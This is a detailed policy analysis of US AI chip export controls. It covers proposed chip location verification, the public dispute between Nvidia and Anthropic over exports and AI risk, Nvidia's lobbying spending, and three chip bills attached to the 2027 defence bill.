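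In an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026, Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could carry out the bill's measures, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). "They never put anything in writing," he said, but in technical discussions their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not reply when the magazine asked it to confirm this. Foster also said he had not asked why Nvidia was not adopting such tools voluntarily.

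Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody else has confirmed the conversations. Still, his account is plausible. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", and the company was already offering a product that showed which country a chip was in.

Foster and the association may both have been describing real views inside the industry. An engineer can be confident of building a feature and still doubt that it will work for every customer or stop smugglers from getting around it. The association was also responding to a bill that, as introduced, required companies to fit location verification to every advanced chip they exported. "Potentially infeasible" is a much weaker objection to the June amendment, which allows inspectors to count servers by hand. That amendment also requires the study of feasibility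 and cost that the industry wanted, but Commerce would have to report on it within 210 days.

The two sides also disagree about how the bill would affect sales. Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology told congressional leaders in June 2026 that it would bring faster export approvals and larger deals, because the government would have less reason to fear diversion. NBC News reported their letter, and Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China* (2026) quotes it. These companies might win business from the bill, but their argument is reasonable for countries such as Malaysia, where the alternative to better tracking may be tighter licensing of the kind BIS introduced in November 2026.

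### Whether the checks would make chips less secure

Nvidia is right about the danger of kill switches. If a command can disable a chip remotely, a thief or a hostile government that learns how to send it can disable many chips at once. Nvidia's chips are so widespread that a flaw in a kill switch built into them could affect a very large number of data centres. Foreign buyers would also be taking a political risk, because a country whose hospitals and banks depend on American chips might lose the use of those chips in a dispute with Washington.

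The case against location checks is weaker. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that they would introduce weaknesses into the systems that chips run, in the United States and allied countries. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the check would be a software update using the chips' existing attestation channel. According to the fund, the check could not read a customer's data or affect the chip's work, and a chip moved to China would keep running normally.

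The reply is mostly convincing. Customers already install Nvidia's drivers and firmware, so they already trust the company not to send them harmful code. A location check requires slightly more trust but gives Nvidia no new kind of power over the chip. It adds some risk because any program that answers outside messages can contain flaws that attackers exploit. Connecting an isolated data centre to the internet only for location checks would not be worth the risk, but under the June text such a site could use inspections instead.

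The Action Fund is less convincing on privacy. It says that location data would stay with companies unless they found evidence of diversion or tampering. Yet both versions of the bill let Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip, and require companies to supply the information. Such a record would help investigators find smugglers, but it would also be a valuable target for spies because it would show who owns the computing power outside the United States and where they keep it.

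Some technology policy experts also worry that a tracking requirement could lead to more intrusive controls inside the chip, Export Compliance Daily reported. Foster's plan for operating licences suggests that at least one sponsor does want such controls. But Congress would have to pass that plan separately, and could reject it even after accepting location checks.

Much of this dispute is about engineering, and a public test could settle some of it. The Action Fund says working prototypes run on Nvidia's H100. It does not describe the test method, the number of chips tested or the size of the errors, so its figure of 50 miles is hard to assess.

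The rate of false alarms matters at least as much as the distance error. Suppose that Commerce checked a million exported chips every month, and that 1% of the honestly held chips missed each check because of repairs or network faults. It would get about 10,000 false alarms a month, far more than BIS could investigate. If it waited for three missed checks in a row, and the faults were independent, only about one honest chip in the million would trigger an alarm:

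1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

A broken server will miss every check until someone repairs it, so real faults are not independent. Waiting three months would also give a smuggler plenty of time to move the chip. Daily checks would shorten the wait to three days but flag more servers that are under repair. To choose between these options, Commerce would need to know how often chips fail the check in ordinary data centres, and whether skilled attackers who own a chip can extract its key.

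## 2025 and 2026: the public dispute between Nvidia and Anthropic

Anthropic is one of the firmest supporters of chip controls among American companies. It is also an Nvidia customer and runs its Claude models partly on Nvidia's chips. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the United States to keep chips like Nvidia's out of China. He and Huang have argued in public since the spring of 2025. They disagree about exports, how dangerous advanced AI is and who should build it. Nvidia has also accused Anthropic of using safety and security arguments to hold back competitors.

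### Amodei's case after DeepSeek

In January 2025, DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, which many people took as a sign that the chip controls had failed. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the model made the controls more important.

He started from the observation that models improve steadily as developers spend more computing power on training them. Researchers also keep finding more efficient methods, which he guessed were cutting the cost of any given level of ability by a factor of about four each year. DeepSeek's V3 model came out well after the American models it was compared with, and Amodei judged it to be behind them by about a factor of two in training cost. So a cost eight times lower would have been normal progress:

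4 × 2 = 8

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that efficiency doesn't reduce the demand for chips, because companies spend the savings on training better models. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China couldn't get that many, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while, and they might use them to build even better ones. He feared that a China with enough chips would put more of its talent and money into military uses and pull ahead. He also wanted the government to ban exports of the H20 to China, which were still legal.

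The point about efficiency is sound, and it rebuts the claim that cheap training makes chip controls pointless. His dividing line of "millions of chips" has held up less well. By Epoch AI's estimate, China already had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, though these were split among many companies. Nvidia was expected to make more than ten times as many in 2026. The controls therefore seem to have affected how far China is behind, not whether it has millions of chips.

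Nvidia's best reply, which a spokesperson gave in May 2025, is that China has half of the world's AI researchers. A country with that much talent may find ways around a chip shortage, though the evidence so far suggests that the controls delay China.

### Baby bumps and lobsters

In March 2025 Anthropic told the Trump administration that it had an opportunity to "close this loophole" by controlling the H20, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025). The government did so a month later. At the end of April, two weeks before exporters had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, Anthropic filed its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which strongly supported the rule and asked for parts of it to be stricter. Anthropic wanted BIS to lower the limit of 1,700 H100s on orders that needed no licence, and Congress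 to give BIS more money for enforcement. It also suggested letting countries buy more chips if they signed agreements with Washington to prevent smuggling.

As evidence that chip controls worked, Anthropic cited Epoch AI's finding that American laboratories had increased their training compute about fivefold a year since late 2021, while Chinese laboratories had increased theirs threefold. But the first controls came in autumn 2022, so they cannot explain the start of the Chinese slowdown.

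The filing also gave examples of smuggling, which vary a great deal in how much they bear on AI chips.

| Example in Anthropic's filing | Goods | Size |
|---|---|---|
| A woman with a false pregnant belly | Intel processors for ordinary computers | 202 processors |
| A shipment of live lobsters | Graphics cards | 70 cards |
| A South Korean company, 2020 to 2023 | Unspecified chips | 53,000 chips worth $12 million |
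| Firms in Singapore, as alleged by prosecutors | Servers with Nvidia chips, for DeepSeek | $390 million |

TechSpot reports how many chips were smuggled in the fake pregnancy belly and with the live lobsters. The South Korean chips cost about $226 each, roughly a hundredth of the price of an H100, so few of them can have been AI accelerators. The Singapore case is the only one of the four that clearly involves a significant number of AI chips.

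Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a blog post about the filing, repeated the claims that chips had been smuggled in a fake pregnancy belly and with live lobsters. It left out the South Korean and Singapore cases, mentioning only "documented cases" worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Nvidia replied that American firms should innovate instead of telling "tall tales" about smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in these ways. Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*, reported that Nvidia also accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Anthropic answered that national security mattered more than any single company's interest.

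Both smuggling attempts really happened, so "tall tales" was wrong. Nvidia was right that nobody could hide a rack of its servers under a coat, and Anthropic had chosen its most colourful examples over its most relevant ones. On the question that mattered, whether a lot of restricted chips were reaching China, Anthropic was right. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, put the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of Nvidia chips. If that includes the power for the rest of the data centre, it is equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s:

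1,500,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 1.1 million

This estimate also counts against Amodei, who had written in January 2025 that a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle.

### How dangerous AI is, and who should build it

At a conference in Paris in June 2025, a journalist asked Huang about Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Huang then described Amodei as believing that AI was "so scary that only they should do it", and so expensive that nobody else should.

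An Anthropic spokesperson denied that Amodei had ever claimed that only Anthropic could build safe AI, and said Amodei wanted a national transparency standard that would apply to Anthropic too. Amodei's earlier essay supports the denial. He wrote that several American companies would have the chips to build extremely capable AI. He wanted to stop China from building it, but did not suggest stopping any of those companies.

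A weaker version of Huang's charge, that Anthropic could gain from regulation without asking for a monopoly, is harder to dismiss. A company with billions of dollars and a large safety staff can follow strict safety rules more easily than a small newcomer can. How much Anthropic gained would depend on the rules. A duty to publish test results for the largest models, for example, would place no burden on a small company that trained only small ones.

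Huang's best argument on safety is for openness. "Don't do it in a dark room and tell me it's safe," he said. Outsiders can find faults that a company has missed or would prefer to hide. Amodei's strongest reply, written in July 2026, was that developers cannot easily put safeguards on a model whose weights anyone can download, and cannot withdraw it once it is out. He is right about that, but it doesn't address Huang's complaint about secrecy. A company could largely meet both concerns by letting independent testers examine a model without publishing its weights.

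Amodei has also warned that humanity may lose control of systems smarter than people, and that criminals or terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons. Anthropic gave some early evidence on weapons in its April 2025 filing, reporting that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave better advice in tests than earlier models on important steps towards a biological weapon. It added in a footnote that the model still made several critical errors. Huang has mostly responded to such warnings by questioning the people who give them. In May 2026 Fortune reported him as saying that some chief executives had a "God complex" about an AI apocalypse, and that their warnings could cause shortages of critical workers. The warnings would do real harm if they led people to avoid useful professions for fear that AI would take them over, but that has no bearing on whether they are correct.

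In their disagreement about jobs, Huang accepted that some would disappear but said that companies hire more people when they become more productive. Amodei was talking about entry-level office work. Both could be right, because companies could hire more people overall while taking on far fewer new graduates.

### What each company stands to gain

Nvidia loses sales under export controls, and Huang's view that they harm America suits the company perfectly.

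Anthropic's interests are less direct but also substantial. It competes with Chinese laboratories, and controls make their models more expensive to train and run. It also needs chips, and complained in its own filing that American laboratories could not get enough of them. Each accelerator that Nvidia cannot sell abroad is one that an American cloud company might buy and rent to Anthropic. Since Anthropic also uses chips from Google and Amazon, it risks less by annoying Nvidia than a company with no other supplier would. Warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its abilities. In September 2026, after leading AI laboratories had asked for a coordinated slowdown and independent oversight, Huang suggested that their alarm about AI-driven cyberattacks was partly a sales pitch, according to *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (Hsiao, 2026).

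These interests are a reason to check what both companies say, but they don't make either of them wrong. One fair test of good faith is whether a company ever takes a position that would cost it money. Supporting chip controls costs Anthropic very little, so it is weak evidence. Its support for the AI Diffusion Rule is slightly better evidence, because the rule would have restricted both exports of Anthropic's own model weights and the foreign data centres of Google and Amazon.

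Anthropic did not sign a letter against broad restrictions on open-weight models that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others had backed, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Outlines its Position on Open-Weight AI* (2026). In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Amodei nevertheless opposed banning American businesses from using such models. He wrote that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal". Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so he was rejecting a measure that would have helped his company. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that he asked instead for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Those controls would also slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors, though less directly.

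Cases where Nvidia argued against its own sales are harder to find. Its support for open-weight models may be sincere, but it can also increase sales, because people who download a model need chips to run it. Huang told legislators in December 2026 that national security requires some limits on chip sales. This was a concession in principle, but the law already imposed such limits.

### Nvidia's investment and the Davos remarks

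In November 2025, six months after accusing Anthropic of manipulating regulators, Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $10 billion in the company. According to Dataconomy, the two also agreed to adapt their technologies to each other. Microsoft joined the deal, and eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) puts Nvidia and Microsoft's combined planned investment at up to $15 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft cloud capacity running on Nvidia's chips, so some of Nvidia's money was likely to return to it as sales.

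Anthropic continued to speak out after the deal. About two weeks later, its head of national security, Chhabra, testified to a Senate subcommittee (*Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025). In January 2026, a week after BIS opened the way for H200 sales to China, Amodei told an interviewer in Davos that the policy was "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). He added that it was like boasting that Boeing had made the casings.

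The comparison to nuclear weapons is exaggerated. A nuclear weapon has one purpose, whereas most H200s would run commercial services, and China already had many similar chips. The remark about Boeing is stronger. Supporters say the sales spread American influence, and Amodei answers that supplying a component matters little if it gives the buyer a dangerous capability. SiliconANGLE (2026) also quotes him as saying that the United States is "many years ahead" in making chips, which was his reason for not giving that advantage away.

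In a blog post that month, he rejected the idea that China could become "addicted" to American chips. He expected China to build its own chip industry whatever the United States did, and thought sales would only help Chinese AI companies in the meantime, according to AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). This is probably the best short answer to Huang's position, and Beijing's decision to hold back H200 imports supports it.

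Nvidia also remained interested in Anthropic despite the criticism. CNA's *Nvidia in talks to invest in Anthropic’s mega IPO* (2026) reports that a source told Reuters in September 2026 that Nvidia was considering investing up to $10 billion in Anthropic's initial public offering. Anthropic went public in November.

Money may have had little effect because the stakes were so unequal. For Nvidia, $10 billion is less than a tenth of one quarter's revenue and a fifth of what Huang said the Chinese market was worth, so it had no financial reason to give up China for good relations with Anthropic. Anthropic had other investors and chip suppliers, so Nvidia could not easily punish it for speaking out.

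### The White House lunch of September 2026

By the autumn of 2026 Amodei and Huang were arguing mainly about regulation. Amodei wanted more regulation and slower development, while Huang wanted no new AI laws. At a White House lunch on 29 September, Huang and other executives questioned Amodei about his public warnings, and he replied that it was important to be honest. Stan (2026), in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*, takes this account from the Wall Street Journal, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the exchange.

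The executives had just agreed to sign a statement of principles on AI safety as the industry's joint response to warnings about AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had drafted it, and Huang, who dismissed many of those warnings, helped persuade the AI laboratories to support it. A voluntary statement suited those who wanted no new laws, but Anthropic continued to ask for them.

### Whose arguments Washington used

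Trump's officials took up Nvidia's arguments much more often than Anthropic's. BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule for reasons close to Nvidia's, two weeks after Anthropic asked it not to. When the administration allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on CNBC that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Amodei later attacked that word. The clearest example is the use of "super intelligence" to mean AI. Huang led a campaign for the term, according to Stan, and Trump made it the executive branch's preferred term on the day of the lunch.

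Anthropic's one early success was the H20 licence requirement of April 2025, which lasted three months. Anthropic may have had little influence on it, since many others had also asked for it. The company's warnings also did little to protect it from the government. On 12 June 2026, a day after Amodei published an essay on AI policy, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to its two newest models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026).

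The administration did not side with Huang on everything. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese AI models over what he called intellectual property theft. Huang objected that the panic was backwards, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US threatens to sanction Chinese AI; Huang pushes back*.

Congress was more receptive to the security argument. Some of Nvidia's allies had tried to discredit supporters of one chip bill by calling them "doomers", as if the dispute were about the end of the world rather than exports, but legislators from both parties still supported controls. At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, opened by saying "our national security was jeopardized", and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of raising profits "by putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix). Anthropic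 had made the same argument in its reply to Nvidia in May 2025, but Gina Raimondo had already made it in 2023. The senators were responding mainly to evidence that Nvidia's chips had reached China, and they would probably have said much the same if Amodei had not written about it.

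## 2023 to December 2026: Nvidia's lobbying operation and the chip bills in Congress

Nvidia spent about $350,000 a year on lobbying before 2025, according to Legis1, a service that summarises official filings, and nearly $5 million in 2025. By then Congress was considering bills that would write limits on AI chip exports into law, so that neither BIS nor a friendly president could remove them alone. In December 2025 congressional leaders dropped a measure Nvidia opposed, which would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones. A year later Nvidia was close to losing on three other bills.

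### From four lobbyists to 34

The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires companies with their own lobbyists to report every quarter how much they spent lobbying the federal government, which bills they lobbied on and which agencies they contacted. They don't have to report how much they spent on each bill. A company's total should include the fees it pays to outside lobbying firms. Those firms report the same fees as income, so adding the two sets of filings together counts the fees twice.

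| Period | Nvidia's reported spending | Chip legislation it lobbied on |
|---|---|---|
| Typical year before 2025 | about $350,000 | |
| 2024, first nine months | at least $480,000 | |
| 2025, first quarter | $940,000 | |
| 2025, second quarter | about $620,000 | |
| 2025, third quarter | $1.9 million | No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act |
| 2025, fourth quarter | about $1.5 million | Chip Security Act, defence bill for 2026 |
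| 2025, whole year | $4.97 million | |
| 2026, first quarter | $1.29 million | Chip Security Act, AI Overwatch Act, Remote Access Security Act, defence bill for 2027 |
| 2026, second quarter | under $1.97 million | |

The total for 2025 comes from the Revolving Door Project, a group that investigates corporate influence on government. ICCR, a coalition of investors, puts the first three quarters at $3.46 million. Quiver Quantitative, an investor data service, lists $940,000 for the first quarter, and Legis1 gives $1.9 million for the third. The second quarter is what remains, in millions of dollars:

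3.46 − 0.94 − 1.90 = 0.62

Nvidia's lobbying staff grew from four people in 2022 to 34, according to *Brian Mast* (Turner, 2026), a summary of a CBS News investigation. Nvidia named only five lobbyists of its own in its filing for the first quarter of 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026), so most of the 34 probably work for outside firms.

Four of those five had worked in government, two for Republicans and two for Democrats. Stewart Barber served in the White House during Trump's first term and in the office of the US Trade Representative. Zachary Isakowitz worked until October 2023 for Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which handles export controls. David Shahoulian was an assistant secretary of homeland security under Biden, and Flynn Rico-Johnson had worked for two Democrats in Congress. The fifth is Ned Finkle, who wrote Nvidia's attack on the AI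 Diffusion Rule.

Nvidia also hired BGR, a Washington lobbying firm that assigned five people to it. Another firm registered ten lobbyists for Nvidia, including Nadeam Elshami, a former chief of staff to the Democratic leader Nancy Pelosi, and apparently Ed Royce, a former Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee (Legis1). Such firms cost Nvidia fairly little. U.S. Senate filings show that one received $120,000 from Nvidia in the last quarter of 2025, and another filing shows $40,000 for the previous quarter.

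Other technology companies still spend more on lobbying than Nvidia, even after its fourteenfold increase. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any big technology company, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. Nvidia spent less than that in all of 2025. Issue One, a group that campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics, counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026, an average of 54 per company.

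Anthropic reported spending $1.97 million on lobbying in the second quarter, more than Nvidia did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that this was 26% more than in the first quarter, which puts Anthropic's first-quarter spending at about $1.56 million, also above Nvidia's $1.29 million. OpenAI spent $1.2 million in the second quarter. None of these companies lobbies only on chips, so the totals don't show which side of the export debate spent more.

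At its late 2026 rate of sales, Nvidia takes in $4.97 million in less than six minutes. Money therefore does not limit its lobbying, and its spending is a poor measure of how much it cares about a bill.

The filings also omit some of Nvidia's most important lobbying. The law counts people as lobbyists only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their time working for a client, so Huang does not appear in the first-quarter filing despite his visits to the White House. ICCR complains that Nvidia does not disclose how much of its payments to trade associations and advocacy groups is spent on lobbying. Nvidia has also formed a political action committee, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia gears up its influence in Washington, forming PAC*. Companies use such committees to pass voluntary employee donations to candidates because US law bars companies from giving to federal candidates directly.

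### Tim Teter and the $10.5 million

Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, has long sat on the board of the Semiconductor Industry Association. On 1 December 2026, CBS News reported in *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* that he had helped direct the association's lobbying and run a nearly $10.5 million effort to keep the industry's sales to China open.

A reader could easily take this to mean that the association spent $10.5 million. In fact it reported only $1.82 million in 2025, according to the Revolving Door Project. With Nvidia's own spending for that year, again in millions of dollars, the total is:

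4.97 + 1.82 = 6.79

That leaves a gap:

10.5 − 6.79 = 3.71

Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, found that the filings do not explain the missing $3.7 million. Outside firms are an unlikely source, because Nvidia would have needed nearly eight of them at $120,000 a quarter each ($480,000 a year), and their fees should already be in its own total. CBS may have included part of 2026. This is only a guess, but nine months at Nvidia's first-quarter rate would come to $3.87 million, which is close to the gap.

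Nearly half of the $10.5 million is apparently Nvidia's own 2025 spending, which covers every subject it lobbied on. The first-quarter filing also lists energy, quantum computing, competition policy and workforce training. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, made a similar mistake in December 2026 when he asked Huang about a reported $5 million spent against his bill. Nvidia spent almost exactly that much on all its federal lobbying in 2025.

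Teter's role may matter more than the sum. Turner reports, citing three sources, that he spoke several times a day to senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. A former official of the association said Teter had co-opted it to fight stricter controls on sales to China. Another former industry official called him an "aggressive attack dog". The association's spending on lobbying in 2025 was the highest in its history, and it honoured Lutnick at an event in March.

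These accounts come mostly from unnamed people, some of whom may have lost arguments to Teter. The association would probably have opposed many of the controls without him, since its other members also sell to China, but he may have changed its priorities and tone. NVIDIA states in its public lobbying policy that a seat on an association's board does not mean it agrees with the association's positions. That disclaimer is reasonable for an ordinary member but hard to apply to a company whose lawyer helped direct the lobbying.

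An association is useful to a company like Nvidia because a senator who would discount Nvidia's complaint about lost sales may listen to a whole industry. If one member steers the association, the senator hears fewer independent views than it seems.

### The GAIN AI Act

In 2025, Nvidia fought the GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence) harder than any other bill. The act would have required chipmakers to offer their advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China or any other country under a US arms embargo. Supporters summarised it as "serve American buyers first; verify no domestic backlog or capacity harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025). The Senate included the measure in the version of the annual defence bill it passed in October 2025.

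In 2025, the rule would have stopped almost all of Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China. Nvidia could not make enough chips for all its customers that year, and it could not have certified that it had no backlog while any American company was waiting for an order. The rule would have been milder than a ban if Nvidia had chips to spare, so its effect would have depended on supply, whatever the government thought about Chinese AI at the time.

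Nvidia argued that the bill would restrict competition worldwide and was unnecessary because the company would never deprive American customers of chips. The second claim somewhat weakens the objection, because if Nvidia already served Americans first, the requirement would mainly have added paperwork and delay. A better argument, which Nvidia seems to have used less, is that the biggest American buyers rent out computing power in competition with Chinese cloud companies, and under this bill they could have blocked a rival's purchase by placing a larger order of their own.

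Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, supported the bill, as Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* reports. It would have kept them ahead of Chinese companies in the queue for scarce hardware. Their support weakens the accusation from Nvidia's side that AI "doomers", people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, were behind the bill, since neither company wants to stop AI development. AI safety groups did lobby for it, alongside legislators whose main concern was China.

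Trump's White House sided with Nvidia and lobbied against the measure, which would have required chipmakers to fill American orders before selling any chips to China. That would have left Trump with less to offer Beijing.

On 3 December 2025 Huang met Trump and senators in Washington and visited the offices of House Speaker Mike Johnson. According to Senator Mike Rounds, Huang and the senators discussed the H20 and Blackwell chips (Reilly (2025), *Nvidia’s Huang Talked H20, Blackwell Chips With Senators*). Elizabeth Warren objected that Huang should testify in public and under oath instead of "pushing his agenda in secret meetings" (The National (2025)).

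By lunchtime that day, a person familiar with the defence bill had told Bloomberg that the GAIN AI Act was not in it (Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025)). The negotiators had therefore probably decided before Huang finished his meetings, and perhaps before he began them. If Nvidia's lobbying kept the act out of the bill, it was the lobbying of the preceding months.

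Six weeks later, BIS adopted part of the idea in its H200 rule, which made sales to China conditional on not delaying any American order. The condition covers fewer chips than the GAIN AI Act would have, and BIS can remove it or check compliance loosely. Nvidia avoided a statute but became subject to a regulation with a similar aim, under an administration that wanted the sales to go ahead.

### Who lobbies for the controls

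Nvidia's opponents in Congress also have money behind them. Anthropic supports chip controls and spends more on lobbying overall than Nvidia does. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund campaigns for the Chip Security Act, and the Institute for Progress publishes much of the research that supporters cite against H200 sales.

Some of this work has a common funder. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has made grants to the Institute for Progress and to the Center for AI Safety, the Action Fund's sister organisation. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Nvidia's allies are right that these links are relevant, as is the Semiconductor Industry Association's funding. But the grants do not explain the positions of Banks or Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas, conservative Republicans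 who had wanted a tougher policy on China for years.

Some outsiders publicly took Nvidia's side. In November 2026 Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* for a defence bill without chip controls because he thought the controls would harm the American industry (Tiahrt 2026).

### Three bills in 2026

After dropping the GAIN AI Act, Congress began advancing other chip bills in early 2026. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act. In March the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act with no votes against. On 15 July Banks announced that the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would include his AI Overwatch Act (WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026)).

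Nvidia had named all three bills in its first-quarter filing, and they are apparently the three that congressional leaders later agreed to attach to the defence bill.

| Bill | What it would do | How that differs from current rules |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months | BIS already presumes that it will refuse such sales, but the president can change that policy |
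| Remote Access Security Act | Let BIS control the use of US chips over the internet by foreign customers | BIS can set conditions when a chip is exported, but has little hold over older chips that are already abroad |
| Chip Security Act | Require checks that exported chips have not gone to forbidden buyers | No general requirement exists |

The Remote Access Security Act addresses a gap in the law underlying export controls. When a Chinese company rents a chip in Malaysia, arguably nobody has exported anything. BIS's November 2026 rule covers new chips going to data centres with large Chinese customers, but not chips that arrived before the rule. The bill would let BIS regulate the rental itself, regardless of when the chip was delivered.

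The bill threatens Nvidia less than a ban would, because Nvidia's customers are the ones renting out the chips. But a Malaysian cloud company that cannot serve Chinese clients will order fewer chips.

The Blackwell ban is the most prominent of the measures, but it would not reduce Nvidia's current sales, because Blackwell chips are far above BIS's limit for case-by-case review. Nvidia would lose the chance that Trump changes his mind, as he did on the H20 and then on the H200. Faisal (2026) points out in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the H200 would remain available to China case by case.

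An earlier version of the ban would have lasted two years. The cut to 18 months gives Nvidia a realistic chance to ask Trump again to allow Blackwell sales before he leaves office. If he signed the bill in December 2026, an 18-month ban could end in June 2028, about seven months before his term ends, while a two-year ban would leave him only a few weeks. By June 2028, though, Blackwell would be more than three years old, and China might want a newer chip.

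### From July to Scott's approval

After July, Nvidia and its competitor AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, as Mills (2026) reported in late September in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. This approach had worked in 2025. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's version had passed only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*), so the White House still had time to press the negotiators.

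But chip sales had become a more awkward subject for the White House. Trump met Xi Jinping again in September, and Senate Democrats, including their leader Chuck Schumer, used the occasion to press Trump on export controls (Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026)). Warren asked Trump to confirm that Huang would not take part in the negotiations, according to Mills.

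Trump's own officials also disagreed. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reported on 11 November, citing unnamed sources, that Trump had approved curbs on Nvidia's sales to China three times and that Lutnick had held them up each time, most recently after a confrontation in the Oval Office. BIS issued its rule on remote access eight days later. The rule may have been one of the delayed measures or a response to the story.

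If the account is right, Trump had agreed to act against Nvidia, and Lutnick, a member of his cabinet, stood in the way. That would change the usual picture of Nvidia's influence, which centers on Huang's access to Trump. Teter reportedly spoke to Lutnick several times a day. But Lutnick was not simply acting for Nvidia, since he had blocked its shipments to the UAE for months in 2025, and he may have had his own reasons to wait, such as trade talks with China.

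Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last to approve adding chip measures to the defence bill. The leaders negotiating the bill wanted his agreement because his committee is responsible for export controls in the Senate. He gave it on 3 December 2026, the day Huang testified before the committee. According to Political Wire, Politico called this his first signal of support for the chip bills. Leaders of both chambers had already agreed to include them, and Faisal, citing Bloomberg, wrote that the full text could appear within days.

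On 5 December, the bills had the support they needed from congressional leaders but were not law. A few negotiators could still remove them, as happened to the GAIN AI Act after the full Senate had passed it. They could also rewrite a provision, for example by adding a waiver that would let the president allow Blackwell sales when he judged them to be in the national interest.

Trump's position is harder to establish than Scott's. In 2025 his White House lobbied against chip limits in the defence bill. In November 2026 sources described him as willing to restrict Nvidia by executive action, but that does not mean he wants Congress to limit his discretion. The day after Scott's approval, he defended Huang in Arizona. He would find it difficult to veto the measures because the defence bill also authorises military pay and weapons programmes. In December 2020 he vetoed that year's defence bill,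 and Congress overrode him.

### Inferring influence from results

Political scientists have a standard way to estimate lobbying success, which they call preference attainment. A researcher records what an organisation wanted before a decision, then measures how close the result came. A score of 1 means the organisation got everything and 0 means it got the worst outcome on offer:

score = 1 − (distance from the result to what it wanted ÷ distance from the worst proposal to what it wanted)

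On the GAIN AI Act, Nvidia wanted no law and got no law, so it scores 1. On the Blackwell ban it presumably wanted zero months, the toughest version had 24, and the current text has 18:

1 − (18 ÷ 24) = 0.25

The method is useful because it relies on public positions and results rather than lobbyists' own accounts. But the score measures success, and an organisation can succeed without influencing anyone. Nvidia would have scored 1 on the GAIN AI Act even if it had spent nothing and the White House had killed the bill for its own reasons. It would also have scored 0.25 on the ban even if the sponsors had shortened it to win over a hesitant senator who never spoke to Nvidia.

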